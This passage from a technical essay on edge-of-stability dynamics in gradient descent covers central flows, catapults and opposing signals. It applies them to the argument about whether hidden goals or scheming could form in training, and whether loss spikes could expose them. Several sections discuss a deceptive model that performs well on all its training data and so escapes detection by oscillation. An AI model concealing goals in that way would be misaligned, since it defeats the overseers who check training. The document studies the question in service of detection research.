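The oscillation makes it hard to see where training is going. Cohen, Damian and colleagues therefore average it out. Over time, the displacement x averages to zero, so the term that throws the weights from side to side disappears. The average of x², written σ², doesn't disappear. What remains is a smooth curve that they call the central flow:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

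Time t counts training steps. As long as the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the central flow is the same as the gradient flow. At the threshold, σ² must be just large enough to stop the sharpness from rising further, which gives σ² = 2α/β, the same balance as before. In the two-equation model, the sharpness ends each complete cycle where it began, so α − ½βx² must average to zero over the cycle, and the average of x² must be 2α/β however high the spike was. In the Vision Transformer run, this formula predicted the measured size of the oscillation well. With several unstable directions, a matrix Σ of the oscillation's variances and covariances replaces σ².

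Substituting this value of σ² into the equation removes only the part of the downhill direction that would raise the sharpness. The central flow is therefore the gradient flow projected so that it stays in the stable region, where the sharpness is at most 2/η. The loss still falls, but more slowly than it would without this constraint, and the weights reach a different point.

Suppose the downhill direction has a component of 3 toward higher sharpness and a component of 4 at right angles to it. Gradient flow follows both components and lowers the loss at a rate of (9 + 16)η = 25η, while the central flow follows only the second component and lowers the loss at 16η. Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove more generally that, for plain gradient descent, the loss along the central flow never rises and, from any given point, falls no faster than under gradient flow. Damian and colleagues had already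 proved, under conditions that include a single unstable direction, that gradient descent stays close to a similar constrained path.

The learning rate now has two effects. It sets the speed of training, as it does for gradient flow, and it also limits how much sharpness training can settle at. Doubling the learning rate halves that limit, so it changes the path training takes as well as its speed.

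The actual weights are almost never on the central flow. They are up on the sides of the valley, where the loss is higher. In a direction with curvature 2/η, an oscillation with variance σ² adds ½ · (2/η) · σ² = σ²/η to the average loss. Summing over all the unstable directions gives

average loss ≈ L(w(t)) + (1/η) tr Σ

where L(w(t)) is the loss on the central flow and tr Σ is the sum of the variances. With η = 0.01 and a typical swing of 0.02 in one direction, the oscillation adds 0.04. The predicted average closely matched the smoothed loss curves of several kinds of network. The oscillation also dominates the gradient. In the same example it adds 4σ²/η² = 16 to the average squared length of the gradient, nearly all of which goes into crossing the valley and back.

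Only the loss on the central flow is guaranteed to fall. The oscillation's contribution to the loss can grow, for example when another direction becomes unstable. Even a smoothed training curve could then rise for a while as the loss on the central flow keeps falling. Averaging the weights over recent steps, or lowering the learning rate before measuring the loss, gives a value closer to the loss on the central flow.

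The network's outputs need no such correction. On a single example, the actual network's output jumps around from step to step, but its average over time stays close to the output on the central flow. The outputs under gradient flow follow a different course. The average outputs can agree even though the average loss is too high. For example, if an output alternates between 0.8 and 1.2 and the target is 1, the average output is exactly right, but the squared error is 0.04 at every step.

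### Where the approximation fails

The derivation of the central flow is informal, and most of the evidence for the flow comes from experiments. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, offers some justification by considering a steep valley with a weak slope of strength ε along its floor. If ε is 0.0001, the weights switch sides at every step, a round of self-stabilization takes on the order of 100 steps, and progress along the valley takes on the order of 10,000. Because these speeds differ so much, one can average over the fast processes, and gradient descent approaches the central flow as ε shrinks. This is a formal calculation, not a proof. It also assumes that the path stays in the stable region, and Berthier notes that for some artificially constructed losses the path leaves that region and the prediction fails.

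Cohen, Damian and colleagues find that on real networks, the central flow becomes a worse approximation as the learning rate increases. With a very large learning rate, training sometimes diverges partway through, which never happens on the central flow. Very large spikes can also send the weights down a different path, and kinks in the activation function, such as ReLU's, make the approximation less accurate. Large spikes and errors from higher-order terms are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error, which limits how well the result applies to language models, since they are usually trained with cross-entropy.

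The original central flows covered plain gradient descent and two adaptive optimizers without momentum. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive central flows for momentum, Adam, and AdamW, the optimizer used in the K2-Horizon run. In their experiments, the flows followed the actual weights through the transition to the edge of stability, so the weights oscillated around a smooth path with these optimizers too, as they do with plain gradient descent.

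The guarantee that the loss falls along this path doesn't extend to every optimizer. Scalar RMSProp divides the learning rate by a running measure of the gradient's size, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues show that the loss on its central flow can rise if the learning rate is large enough. In plain gradient descent, the oscillation is only as large as it must be to hold the sharpness at a fixed threshold, so its push toward flatter regions can never outweigh the descent. In Scalar RMSProp, the oscillation also makes the gradients larger, which shortens the steps and moves the threshold. Together these effects can produce a wider oscillation, and the push can then be strong enough to raise the loss. People train large language models with adaptive optimizers, so this exception may matter more than the guarantee for plain gradient descent.

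### What is left of the argument about hidden goals

At any learning rate people would want to use, some updates raise these classifiers' training loss. This contradicts the first premise of the argument that a hidden goal can form without any visibly worse stage. But plain gradient descent comes close to satisfying that premise, because its steps oscillate around a continuous path on which the loss never rises. Such a path can't cross a loss barrier, so where training stays close to it, the temporary rises in loss don't lead training to a goal that a steadily improving path couldn't reach. Carlsmith's doubt, that there may be no continuous path to scheming on which every small change helps, applies to this path too.

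Training at the edge of stability does follow a different path from training with infinitely small steps, because it can't keep a change that raises the sharpness, however much that change would lower the loss. Writers on hidden goals tend to ask which small change to a model would improve its performance most, but that is the wrong question here for the same reason. The two paths can be far apart. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the sharpness of VGG, the image classifier that would need about fifty times as many steps to stay below the threshold, rises from 6.3 to about 2,228 on the path of infinitely small steps. Their fast run used a learning rate of 0.16, for which the threshold is only 12.5, so it could not have settled anywhere near the sharpest models on that path.

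Image classifiers have already been trained both normally and with steps small enough to keep the loss falling, which is the comparison that would test reachability. The two runs end at different weights, and their outputs develop differently. This doesn't establish whether the networks differ in any way that matters for safety. The central-flow analysis treats the network as a black box, so it can't show what a sharper network computes that a flatter one doesn't, and an image classifier has no goals to compare.

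These setbacks are also poor evidence that a hidden tendency has emerged, since the width of the oscillation is enough to explain a rise in the average loss. The weights cross from one side of the central flow to the other at nearly every step, so if a small swing pushes an output up on one step, it tends to push it down on the next. A checkpoint from the middle of a swing might give a strange answer, but the next checkpoint would probably err in the opposite direction, and the average would be close to the output of the network on the central flow. The swings may still affect some training examples more than others. Very large spikes are harder to dismiss, because they can move the weights off the central flow for good, and then the guarantee that the loss falls along that flow no longer applies to where training ends up.

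## A two-weight network thrown out of a steep valley

The image classifiers approached the stability threshold from below, so self-stabilization usually stopped their oscillations while they were still small. If the curvature instead starts far above 2/η, because the starting point is steep or the learning rate has just been raised, the loss can shoot up within a few steps and the weights can end up somewhere much flatter. This is called a catapult, and it can happen in a network with only two weights.

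### The valley and a run through it

The network multiplies its input x by one weight and then by the other, so its output is w₁w₂x. Its only training example has input 1 and target 1, so the loss is L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) uses this network as the smallest model with a loss spike.

The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, for example at (1, 1), (2, ½) and (4, ¼). These points form the floor of a curved valley whose walls get steeper toward the ends. On the floor, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 along the valley and w₁² + w₂² across it. The curvature across the valley is 2 at (1, 1), where it is lowest, 4.25 at (2, ½) and about 16 at (4, ¼). With η = 0.5 the stability threshold is 4, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at the other two points.

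Let e = w₁w₂ − 1 be the error. One step of gradient descent gives

new w₁ = w₁ − ηew₂

new w₂ = w₂ − ηew₁

Suppose training starts at (2.2, 0.5), close to the floor but in the steep part. The product is 1.1, so the error is 0.1. The first step subtracts 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025 from w₁ and 0.5 × 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.11 from w₂. The new product is 2.175 × 0.39 = 0.848, so the output was 0.1 too high and is now 0.152 too low. The run continues like this:

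| Step | Weights | Product w₁w₂ | Loss | w₁² + w₂² | w₁² − w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20, 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.005 | 5.09 | 4.59 |
| 1 | 2.18, 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.012 | 4.88 | 4.58 |
| 2 | 2.20, 0.56 | 1.22 | 0.025 | 5.17 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 2.14, 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 4.69 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 2.19, 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.112 | 5.27 | 4.37 |
| 5 | 2.04, 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.239 | 4.17 | 4.12 |
| 6 | 2.09, 0.86 | 1.79 | 0.309 | 5.09 | 3.63 |
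| 7 | 1.75, 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.441 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| 8 | 1.77, 0.86 | 1.52 | 0.133 | 3.86 | 2.39 |
| 9 | 1.55, 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.072 | 2.55 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 1.62, 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.008 | 3.12 | 2.15 |

The loss rises for seven steps in a row, to 88 times its starting value, and three steps later it is below 0.01. The weights settle near (1.59, 0.63), where the curvature is about 2.93.

The error grows at first because each step multiplies it by roughly 1 − η(w₁² + w₂²), which is about −1.5 at the start. The last column explains why the growth stops. The two update rules imply that

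new (w₁² − w₂²) = (1 − η²e²)(w₁² − w₂²)

so every step in this run shrinks the gap between the squared weights, whichever side of the valley the weights are on. Small errors hardly change it, but the step after the peak cuts it by 22 percent. On the floor, a smaller gap means a smaller w₁² + w₂², so the bouncing carries the weights toward the gentle part of the valley.

*Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) uses this identity to prove that gradient descent can leave a minimum that is too sharp and converge to a flatter one, for a class of losses that includes binary cross-entropy. In the theorem, training starts only slightly above the threshold and ends just below it. Squared error doesn't meet the theorem's condition, and the run in the table ends at 2.93, well below the threshold of 4.

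With very small steps, the gap would stay at 4.59. The weights would slide down to the nearest part of the floor, at about (2.19, 0.46), and stop there with a curvature of about 5. So the catapult takes the weights somewhere that steady improvement from the same start wouldn't.

But both end points compute the same function. Wherever w₁w₂ = 1, the network returns its input unchanged for every x, not only for the training example. During the catapult it returns a wrong multiple of x, between 0.06 and 1.79. This is the error from the start of the run, which grows and changes sign at every step. A copy of the network saved at step 7 would be badly wrong, but it would not contain a second function that normal performance had concealed. This network is too small to contain one, so the example can't rule out such exposure in larger networks. It does show that a loss can rise 88-fold without exposing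 a hidden function.

### How large the learning rate can be

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, discovered catapults in wide networks and solved a simple case exactly. Their model has one hidden layer of n units, no nonlinearity and one training example with target 0. For curvature they use λ, the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a table that records how strongly a weight change that alters the output on one example also alters it on another. In the two-weight network λ is simply w₁² + w₂², and in wide networks it behaves much like the sharpness. If f is the network's output, each step gives

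new λ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

So λ falls as long as ηλ is below 4. The outcome of training depends on η and λ₀, the initial value of λ. If η is below 2/λ₀, the loss goes down and λ barely changes. If η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the output grows until f² is comparable to n, then λ drops below 2/η and training converges. If η is above 4/λ₀, the loss grows without limit. Because the output grows exponentially during a catapult, the number of steps it takes increases only with the logarithm of n.

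Lewkowycz and colleagues then checked these limits on image classifiers trained with squared error and without momentum. The lower limit matched their results well. With ReLU units, the upper limit was about 12/λ₀ instead of 4/λ₀, for reasons they couldn't fully explain. In their examples, the loss rose and came back down in fewer than ten steps. Meltzer and Liu later proved in *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets* (2023) that catapults occur in a larger class of two-layer networks. They also found that larger learning rates leave more of a ReLU network's hidden units inactive.

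For a fixed number of steps, Lewkowycz and colleagues always got the best test accuracy with a learning rate in the catapult range. This comparison favours large learning rates, since tiny steps don't move the weights far. They therefore also compared runs with the same number of steps multiplied by learning rate, each followed by a period at a common low rate. A large residual network (a Wide ResNet) still did best in the catapult range. A smaller convolutional network did equally well at all learning rates up to the maximum, and its accuracy was unrelated to curvature.

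That second result is a reason not to assume that flatter minima are better. The two-weight network is another, because it computes the same function at curvatures of 5 and 2.93. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) makes the same point about the literature in general, arguing that a preference for flat minima helps only if they are better and that researchers have not established that they are.

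### When the minima behave differently

Most networks can fit their training data in many ways that disagree on new inputs, so a catapult can change how the final model behaves on those inputs. In *Gradient Descent with Polyak's Momentum Finds Flatter Minima via Large Catapults*, Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a simple model on 50 examples with 100 input variables, only five of which affected the target. They raised the learning rate gradually. Plain gradient descent went through a series of small catapults and ended just below the stability threshold. Gradient descent with momentum went through one large catapult and ended far below the threshold. If the starting weights were large enough, the test loss then dropped almost to zero with momentum, but not with plain gradient descent.

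Their explanation is that momentum prolongs self-stabilization, so the weights keep drifting toward flatter regions even after the sharpness has fallen below the threshold. In a two-weight example, momentum made the sharpness fall 3.9 times as far, although the learning rate was only 1.9 times as large. Switching momentum on when the sharpness crossed the threshold also produced a larger drop than plain gradient descent. But momentum also raises the threshold, so at the same learning rate it can prevent a catapult.

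Training on batches can also make the loss spike, because each batch has its own curvature and a learning rate that suits most batches may be too large for a few. In *Catapults in SGD*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained three small networks on CIFAR-10 images. Of the steps on which the training loss rose, 95 to 97 percent used a batch for which the learning rate was too large. The spikes came almost entirely from one component of the network's errors, the one that the weights could change fastest. The rest of the error kept falling almost steadily, even during the spikes.

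Zhu and colleagues also measured which changes to the input most affect the network's output, and scored how closely these match the changes that most affect the function that generated the data. A score of 1 is a perfect match. On one synthetic task, training on all 2,000 examples at once gave a score of 0.81 and a test loss of 0.74. Training in batches of five produced more catapults, a score of 0.95 and a test loss of 0.42. At one twentieth of the learning rate, batch size made little difference.

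Lowering the learning rate also weakens the effect of batch noise, so that last comparison doesn't isolate catapults. A better test is to train on all the data at each step, which removes batch noise. When Zhu and colleagues did this and raised the learning rate several times to set off repeated catapults, both the score and the test performance improved with each additional catapult. The benefit disappeared when the target depended on every direction in the input. In *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2022) increased the noise without changing the learning rate and found that this could not replace a large learning rate. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) attributes the largest spikes to catapults and batch noise acting together.

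These experiments compare finished networks. If a catapult changes which features a network relies on, the resulting behaviour wasn't there before, so it doesn't count as exposure.

### Faster progress through a rising loss

A temporary rise in the loss can also make training faster. This has been proved for one standard problem, logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and uses its sign to choose between two classes. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1 and some dividing line through the origin separates the classes, with every example at least γ away from it. The curvature of the loss is then never more than ¼, so the descent lemma guarantees improvement for any η below 8. But the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, and it flattens as they grow, so training with a small, fixed η is very slow.

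Wu, Bartlett and colleagues proved in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (2024) that gradient descent converges here at any constant learning rate η. The loss may oscillate at first, but once it reaches 1/η it falls at every later step. If η is proportional to the number of steps T, the final loss is about 1/T², ignoring logarithmic factors. They also constructed a dataset of two examples on which gradient descent with a constant learning rate can't reduce the loss faster than order 1/T if the loss never rises.

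The two examples, (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and (γ, −½√(1 − γ²)), belong to the same class. They share a small first coordinate, but their second coordinates have opposite signs, so they push the second weight in opposite directions. With γ = 0.05, a learning rate of η = 100 and weights starting at zero, the first step moves the second weight in the direction that favors the first example, whose second coordinate is larger. The model then gets the second example badly wrong, and the loss jumps from 0.69 to 3.06. Avoiding the jump requires a much smaller η, but a constant learning rate would then stay small for the rest of the run, when larger steps would be useful.

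A learning rate that grows as the loss falls does better still. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, compare the number of steps each approach needs to reach a loss of ε. Constant factors and some logarithms are left out here:

| Learning rate | Can the loss rise? | Steps needed | For ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, constant | No | 1/(γ²ε) | 1,000,000/γ² |
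| Large, constant | Yes | 1/(γ²√ε) | 1,000/γ² |
| Small, growing as the loss falls | No | ln(1/ε)/γ² | 14/γ² |
| Large, growing as the loss falls | Yes | 1/γ² | 1/γ² |

The last row applies to the average of the weights over the run. Zhang and colleagues prove that on some datasets no method that uses only full-data gradients can beat this result by more than a constant factor. They also prove that with this kind of growing learning rate, a run whose loss never rises can need a number of steps proportional to ln(1/ε). So allowing the loss to rise helps. But adjusting the learning rate helps more, since the third row beats the second by a wide margin without the loss ever rising.

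Two newer results improve the second row. *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) shows that, for data with two input variables, the length of the oscillating phase doesn't depend on η, provided η is large enough. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) proves that in any number of dimensions the number of steps needed grows only as a power of ln(1/ε), but the exponent can be large. For γ = 0.1 and data that vary in three dimensions, the exponent is 15, and ln(1,000,000) to the fifteenth power is about 10¹⁷. The older bound is therefore still more useful for realistic targets.

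Similar gains appear in related problems. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) shows that, when a penalty keeps the weights small, large steps reduce the number of steps needed from about κ to about √κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) gives an extreme case in which, from certain starting points, the first step raises the loss to the order of η and the second makes it exponentially small.

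### Over a barrier or along the floor

Logistic regression can't show whether setbacks carry training across loss barriers, because its loss is convex and has no barriers. The question matters for hidden goals because Carlsmith doubts that every small change on the way to scheming would improve the reward. If catapults cross barriers, the lack of a path that improves the reward at every step is less reassuring.

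In the two-weight network, the catapult crosses no barrier. The valley floor runs without interruption from (2.19, 0.46), where small steps would have ended, to (1.59, 0.63), and the loss is zero all the way. Small steps don't follow the floor because the gradient there is zero. Each bounce of the catapult also passes over the floor, so the loss between two successive positions dips lower than at either one, whereas a barrier would make it rise higher than at both.

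Long steps can cross a real barrier, though. The network has a second valley, where both weights are negative, and any continuous path between the valleys passes through w₁w₂ = 0, where the loss is 0.5. At (2, 2) the gradient is (6, 6), so with η = 0.5 a single step lands on (−1, −1), at the bottom of the other valley. The recorded loss falls from 4.5 to 0, so the run shows no setback even though it crossed a barrier. The catapult run crossed no barrier, although its loss rose 88-fold.

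Large networks are harder to interpret. In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) measured the training loss at ten points between the weights before and after each update. For an image classifier, none of the 450 updates in the first or tenth pass through the data crossed a barrier. Five did in the 25th pass and 13 in the 100th, and those barriers were low. But the lowest loss on the line between successive positions rose and fell from one update to the next, as if the valley floor had bumps and the weights passed above them. A run with small steps might get stuck at such a bump, though there may be a way around it, because the lowest point on one line isn't necessarily the lowest point nearby.

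Measuring the loss on a straight line between distant points doesn't settle it either. Halfway along the line between the two-weight network's two minima, the loss is 0.0003, a tiny bump that exists only because the valley bends. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) examined straight lines from starting weights to final weights. In several runs that had climbed over large barriers, the loss fell all the way along the line. In another case, the line crossed a barrier with a much flatter region beyond it, as one would expect after a catapult. The paper calls its evidence on catapults inconclusive.

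The best evidence that gradient descent can escape a true local minimum comes from Mohtashami and colleagues. They prove it for a class of functions in which a very sharp minimum is surrounded by a gentler slope toward a better minimum. From a random start, a large learning rate almost surely leads to the better minimum, while a small learning rate can get stuck in the sharp minimum. They also found a point in a real network's training from which small steps converged to a nearby minimum, while large steps raised the loss and ended at a different minimum. They don't claim that neural networks belong to the class in their proof, and a level valley floor may still connect the real network's two minima, as it does in the two-weight network.

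## Which training examples get worse during an oscillation

When the weights of an image classifier swing across a steep valley of the loss surface, the average loss may barely change while the loss on a few pictures increases several times over. These pictures tend to share a conspicuous feature, such as a blue sky, and the increase shows that the network relies on that feature. The average changes little because most pictures lack the feature, and among those that have it, the loss falls on some and rises on others.

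### Blue sky and the class "plane"

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, using all of CIFAR-10 for every step of gradient descent. They recorded the loss on each training picture and picked out the pictures whose loss rose or fell the most in a step. These were largely the same pictures from step to step. The researchers sorted these pictures into groups by eye and represented each group with twenty clear examples.

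The groups came in pairs, such as planes against a blue sky and other things against a blue sky. At one step, the update raised the probability of "plane" for all pictures with a lot of sky, so the loss fell on the planes and jumped on the other group. The next step did the reverse. These pictures were such a small part of the data that the training loss barely reflected the growing swings until it suddenly spiked. Rosenfeld and Risteski call features like the sky opposing signals because they produce large gradients that point in opposite directions for different groups of examples.

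The dominant pair changed during training. In a poster on the same work, Rosenfeld and Risteski show background colour swinging in the first 60 steps, then large areas of red (cars against everything else) around steps 110 to 170. Wheels and headlights (cars against trucks) follow around step 2,800, and grass texture (frogs against everything else) around step 3,100.

Sorting pictures by eye makes it easy to see patterns that aren't there. An earlier version of the paper therefore includes the unsorted pictures at four points in training, for three kinds of classifier and several random starts. Rosenfeld and Risteski also give the predicted class before and after each update. Often a single update tied a feature to a new class, and the network then predicted that class for most pictures with the feature. They consider the groupings obvious, though not entirely objective.

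### How the average hides the swing

A made-up example shows how large the swings can get before anyone notices. Let z be how strongly sky counts as evidence for "plane" in the network. Suppose the loss is (1 − z)² on planes with sky and (1 + z)² on other pictures with sky. Each group makes up one percent of the data, and the loss on everything else stays at 0.5. The average loss is lowest at z = 0, but the learning rate is too large for z to settle there, so each step multiplies z by −1.5.

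| Step | z | Loss on planes with sky | Loss on other pictures with sky | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.511 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 1.69 | 0.49 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.10 | 0.514 |
| 3 | −0.68 | 2.81 | 0.11 | 0.519 |

In the last step, the loss on the planes rises more than ninefold and the training loss rises by one percent. If the loss on the other 98 percent of the data fell by 0.01 per step, the training loss would fall throughout.

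A real network gets into this position because sky is the easiest feature to use. With random weights, the network has no features that distinguish a bird from a plane, but it already responds strongly to large areas of blue. It can reduce the loss fastest by learning how often pictures with sky show each class. Gradient descent suppresses variation unrelated to the labels, but it keeps a feature like sky, and may amplify it, because the feature is useful until the network learns better ones.

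As the network learns those better features, the valley gets steeper. Rosenfeld and Risteski show why in a simplified two-layer linear network, which weights its input features and then multiplies the sum by an output weight c. The curvature along the weights on the opposing signal is αc², where α measures the signal's strength. The network has to increase c to fit the useful features, and doubling c quadruples this curvature, even if the weights on the opposing signal are close to zero.

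This is a possible explanation for progressive sharpening. Rosenfeld and Risteski also conjecture that opposing signals directly cause the edge of stability. The evidence for that is weaker. Spikes in the training loss coincide with swings in the outlier groups, but the same instability could cause both. Their proofs cover the simplified network only until the oscillation begins.

The same alternation also occurred in a small network fitted to a smooth curve at evenly spaced points, where no training example is unusual in the ordinary sense. The affected examples were neighbouring points at one end of the curve. Whether an example is an outlier therefore depends partly on the network's internal features, so one can't always identify these examples by inspecting the data before training.

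### A shortcut that comes into view

Rosenfeld and Risteski gave the network a plain block of sky colour to check that it was responding to sky and not to something else in the pictures. Early in training, the network's internal response to the block grew rapidly. Then the predicted probability of "plane" (and to a lesser extent "ship") began going up at one step and down at the next. Blocks of other colours and a picture of grass gave similar results.

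This is the best small-scale evidence that a setback can expose something normal performance conceals, and it does fairly well on the four tests for exposure. The change is specific, since the network reassigns pictures that share a feature rather than failing at random. The network was also using the feature before the disturbance, because its response to the blue block grew before the swings began. Each swing lasts only a step, but the alternation continues for dozens of steps, so weights saved at two successive steps in that period would show both sides of it. The last test is that the behaviour shows on inputs someone examines, and it passes only because Rosenfeld and Risteski tracked the loss on every picture. The training loss alone would have shown a spike, but not that it involved pictures with sky.

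The swings exaggerate the network's reliance on a feature. A network that labels nearly every image with sky a plane, and hardly any a step later, did neither when it was stable. The oscillation therefore identifies the feature, but it is a poor guide to how much the network normally relies on it, or even in which direction. Testing the network on a blue block while it was stable could also have revealed the feature, but without the oscillation, someone would have had to guess which block to try.

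It's much less clear that an oscillation would reveal a hidden goal in this way. Reliance on sky is a shortcut, a crude rule that often gives the right answer, rather than a goal the network pursues or has reason to conceal. More importantly, the pairs exist only because the shortcut hurts performance on some training examples. Suppose an agent heads for the right-hand edge of every level and has trained only on levels with the coin at that edge. Its rule never hurts its performance in training, so there is no group of examples on which the gradient opposes the rule. A deceptive model that performs well on all its training data would be in the same position. An oscillation might still disturb such a model in some revealing way, but the sky experiment gives no particular reason to expect it.

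### What the oscillation does to the shortcut

The oscillation also weakens the shortcut it exposes. Rosenfeld and Risteski trained VGG-11, another image classifier, with a learning rate of 0.1 and again with a much smaller one that kept it close to gradient flow. In the first run, the network's internal response to the coloured blocks slowly shrank after training reached the edge of stability, while in the second it kept growing.

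The made-up example can explain the difference if the network can also change s, the size of its response to sky. The losses on the two groups are then (1 − sz)² and (1 + sz)². Their sum is 2 + 2s²z², and its slope with respect to s is 4sz². When z = 0, the network is balanced and the slope is zero, so gradient descent leaves s unchanged. When z is nonzero, the slope is positive and gradient descent reduces s. This is self-stabilization again, with the sharpness falling because the network responds less to one particular feature.

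So a run that improves almost steadily can end up relying more on a shortcut than one that keeps getting temporarily worse. This matters for reachability because the earlier comparisons of fast and slow training showed that the networks had different weights and outputs, but not what they had learned differently. Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that the growing shortcuts might explain why networks trained close to gradient flow do worse on new data. Their measurement doesn't establish this, since a network can respond strongly to a blue block internally without making more mistakes on real pictures. They also note that some methods that reduce oscillation improve performance on new data, so oscillating isn't always an advantage.

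### Splitting a run at the edge of stability

Comparing two complete runs with different learning rates can't easily separate the effect of the oscillation from the learning rate's other effects. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) therefore split a single run in two. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using full-data gradient descent, squared error and a learning rate of 0.01. When the sharpness reached the threshold of 200, one branch continued unchanged, while the other started from the same weights with the learning rate halved, which raised its threshold to 400. The second branch then stayed below the edge of stability until its sharpness reached the new threshold, much as in the runs where Cohen, Kaur and colleagues cut the learning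 rate partway through.

Kwag and colleagues repeated this with five random starts and tracked four groups of 50 training images. In the table, alignment measures how closely a group's gradient lines up with the direction of greatest curvature, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (along the same line). The values are medians from shortly after the sharpness reached 200.

| Group | How they selected or made it | Alignment | Branch with the lower loss |
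|---|---|---|---|
| Inliers | Pictures close to the average of their class | 0.02 | Halved learning rate |
| Boundary points | Pictures whose nearest neighbours are a mix of both classes | 0.09 | Halved learning rate |
| Input-outliers | Correctly labelled pictures, altered to lie far from the other class | 0.68 | Unchanged learning rate |
| Output-outliers | Typical pictures with the wrong label | 0.47 | Unchanged learning rate |

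Staying at the edge of stability thus helped the network fit the two kinds of outliers but slowed its progress on ordinary and ambiguous pictures. This is compatible with the large swings that Rosenfeld and Risteski saw in their outliers, because a group's loss can jump up and down from step to step and still fall faster over hundreds of steps.

Kwag and colleagues compare the branches at equal values of learning rate times steps, so the smaller learning rate doesn't simply make one branch slower. If ordinary training lowers the loss on every group, a slowdown would also hurt every group, but two groups did better and two did worse.

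The central flow, the smooth path underneath the oscillation, suggests where the difference comes from. If ℓ is the average loss on one group, then along this path

dℓ/dt = −η[∇ℓ·∇L + ½σ²∇ℓ·∇S]

where S is the sharpness and σ² the variance of the oscillation. Both branches have the first term, which is the group's share of ordinary progress. Only the branch at the edge has the second, which comes from the push toward lower sharpness. A group benefits from that push if changes that lower the sharpness also lower its own loss. Kwag and colleagues calculated ∇ℓ·∇S directly in three runs. At 77 percent of the checkpoints they used, the group with the largest value was also the one with the highest alignment. Chance would give 25 percent.

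### Distance alone isn't enough

Kwag and colleagues had made the input-outliers by moving pictures in a shared direction, away from the average of the other class. To test whether the pictures benefited just because they were so unusual, the researchers moved them equally far in random directions at right angles to the original one. The alignment collapsed, the group's influence on the steepest direction fell by a factor of about ten, and most of the advantage disappeared. The examples need to pull the weights the same way, because the effects of fifty unusual examples that each pull in a different direction largely cancel out.

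The gradients also have to stay large. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on an example shrinks as the network assigns more probability to the right answer. When Kwag and colleagues switched to this loss, the input-outliers stayed aligned with the steepest direction but lost most of their influence, and only the wrongly labelled pictures still benefited. This result may be more relevant to language models, which usually train with cross-entropy.

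The researchers had constructed both outlier groups, so they also checked the pictures in the original data. Before the edge of stability, a picture's distance from its class average was almost unrelated to its gradient's alignment with the steepest direction (a rank correlation of −0.11). At the edge, the correlation rose to a moderate 0.39, but it later fell and turned negative. These correlations are with alignment, not with how much the network's loss on each picture improved.

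When Kwag and colleagues used cats and dogs instead of cars and trucks, the boundary points were the most distant group and benefited most. The network at the edge also did better on boundary pictures from the test set that the researchers had altered slightly to cause mistakes. When they moved the input-outliers farther away, the input-outliers again benefited most in training, and the branch with the halved learning rate did better on the altered pictures. The test used only one random start and 50 pictures, but if the result holds up, temporary instability changes what a finished network is good at, in a way that depends on the data.

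The trade-off also weakens with more classes. On small versions of ImageNet pictures, input-outliers gained from staying at the edge with two or three classes, but with five or ten classes every group did better in the branch that left the edge. Kwag and colleagues attribute this to several steep directions competing, and to the network having already fitted the outliers by the time it reaches the edge. The branches also end up much more alike if they split well after the sharpness has levelled off.

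### Language models: swings and plain conflict

Rosenfeld and Risteski also found opposing signals in text when they trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on web pages. One pair of groups consisted of passages ending in a colon. The next token was a line break in one group, as before a list, and "the" in the other, as in the middle of a sentence. Another pair involved closing quotation marks, which some writers put before the full stop and others after it. These pairs are as easy to interpret as the sky example. The model relies on a punctuation mark when it should use the rest of the passage.

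Practical training uses random batches and adaptive optimizers, which make the pattern less regular. In an image classifier trained on batches of 128 pictures, one group in a pair still got worse as the other improved, but not at every step, since a batch may contain more of one group than the other. When Rosenfeld and Risteski used Adam with all the data, the response to the coloured blocks shrank quickly and the oscillation soon stopped. A better optimizer may therefore leave less time to detect a shortcut from the oscillation.

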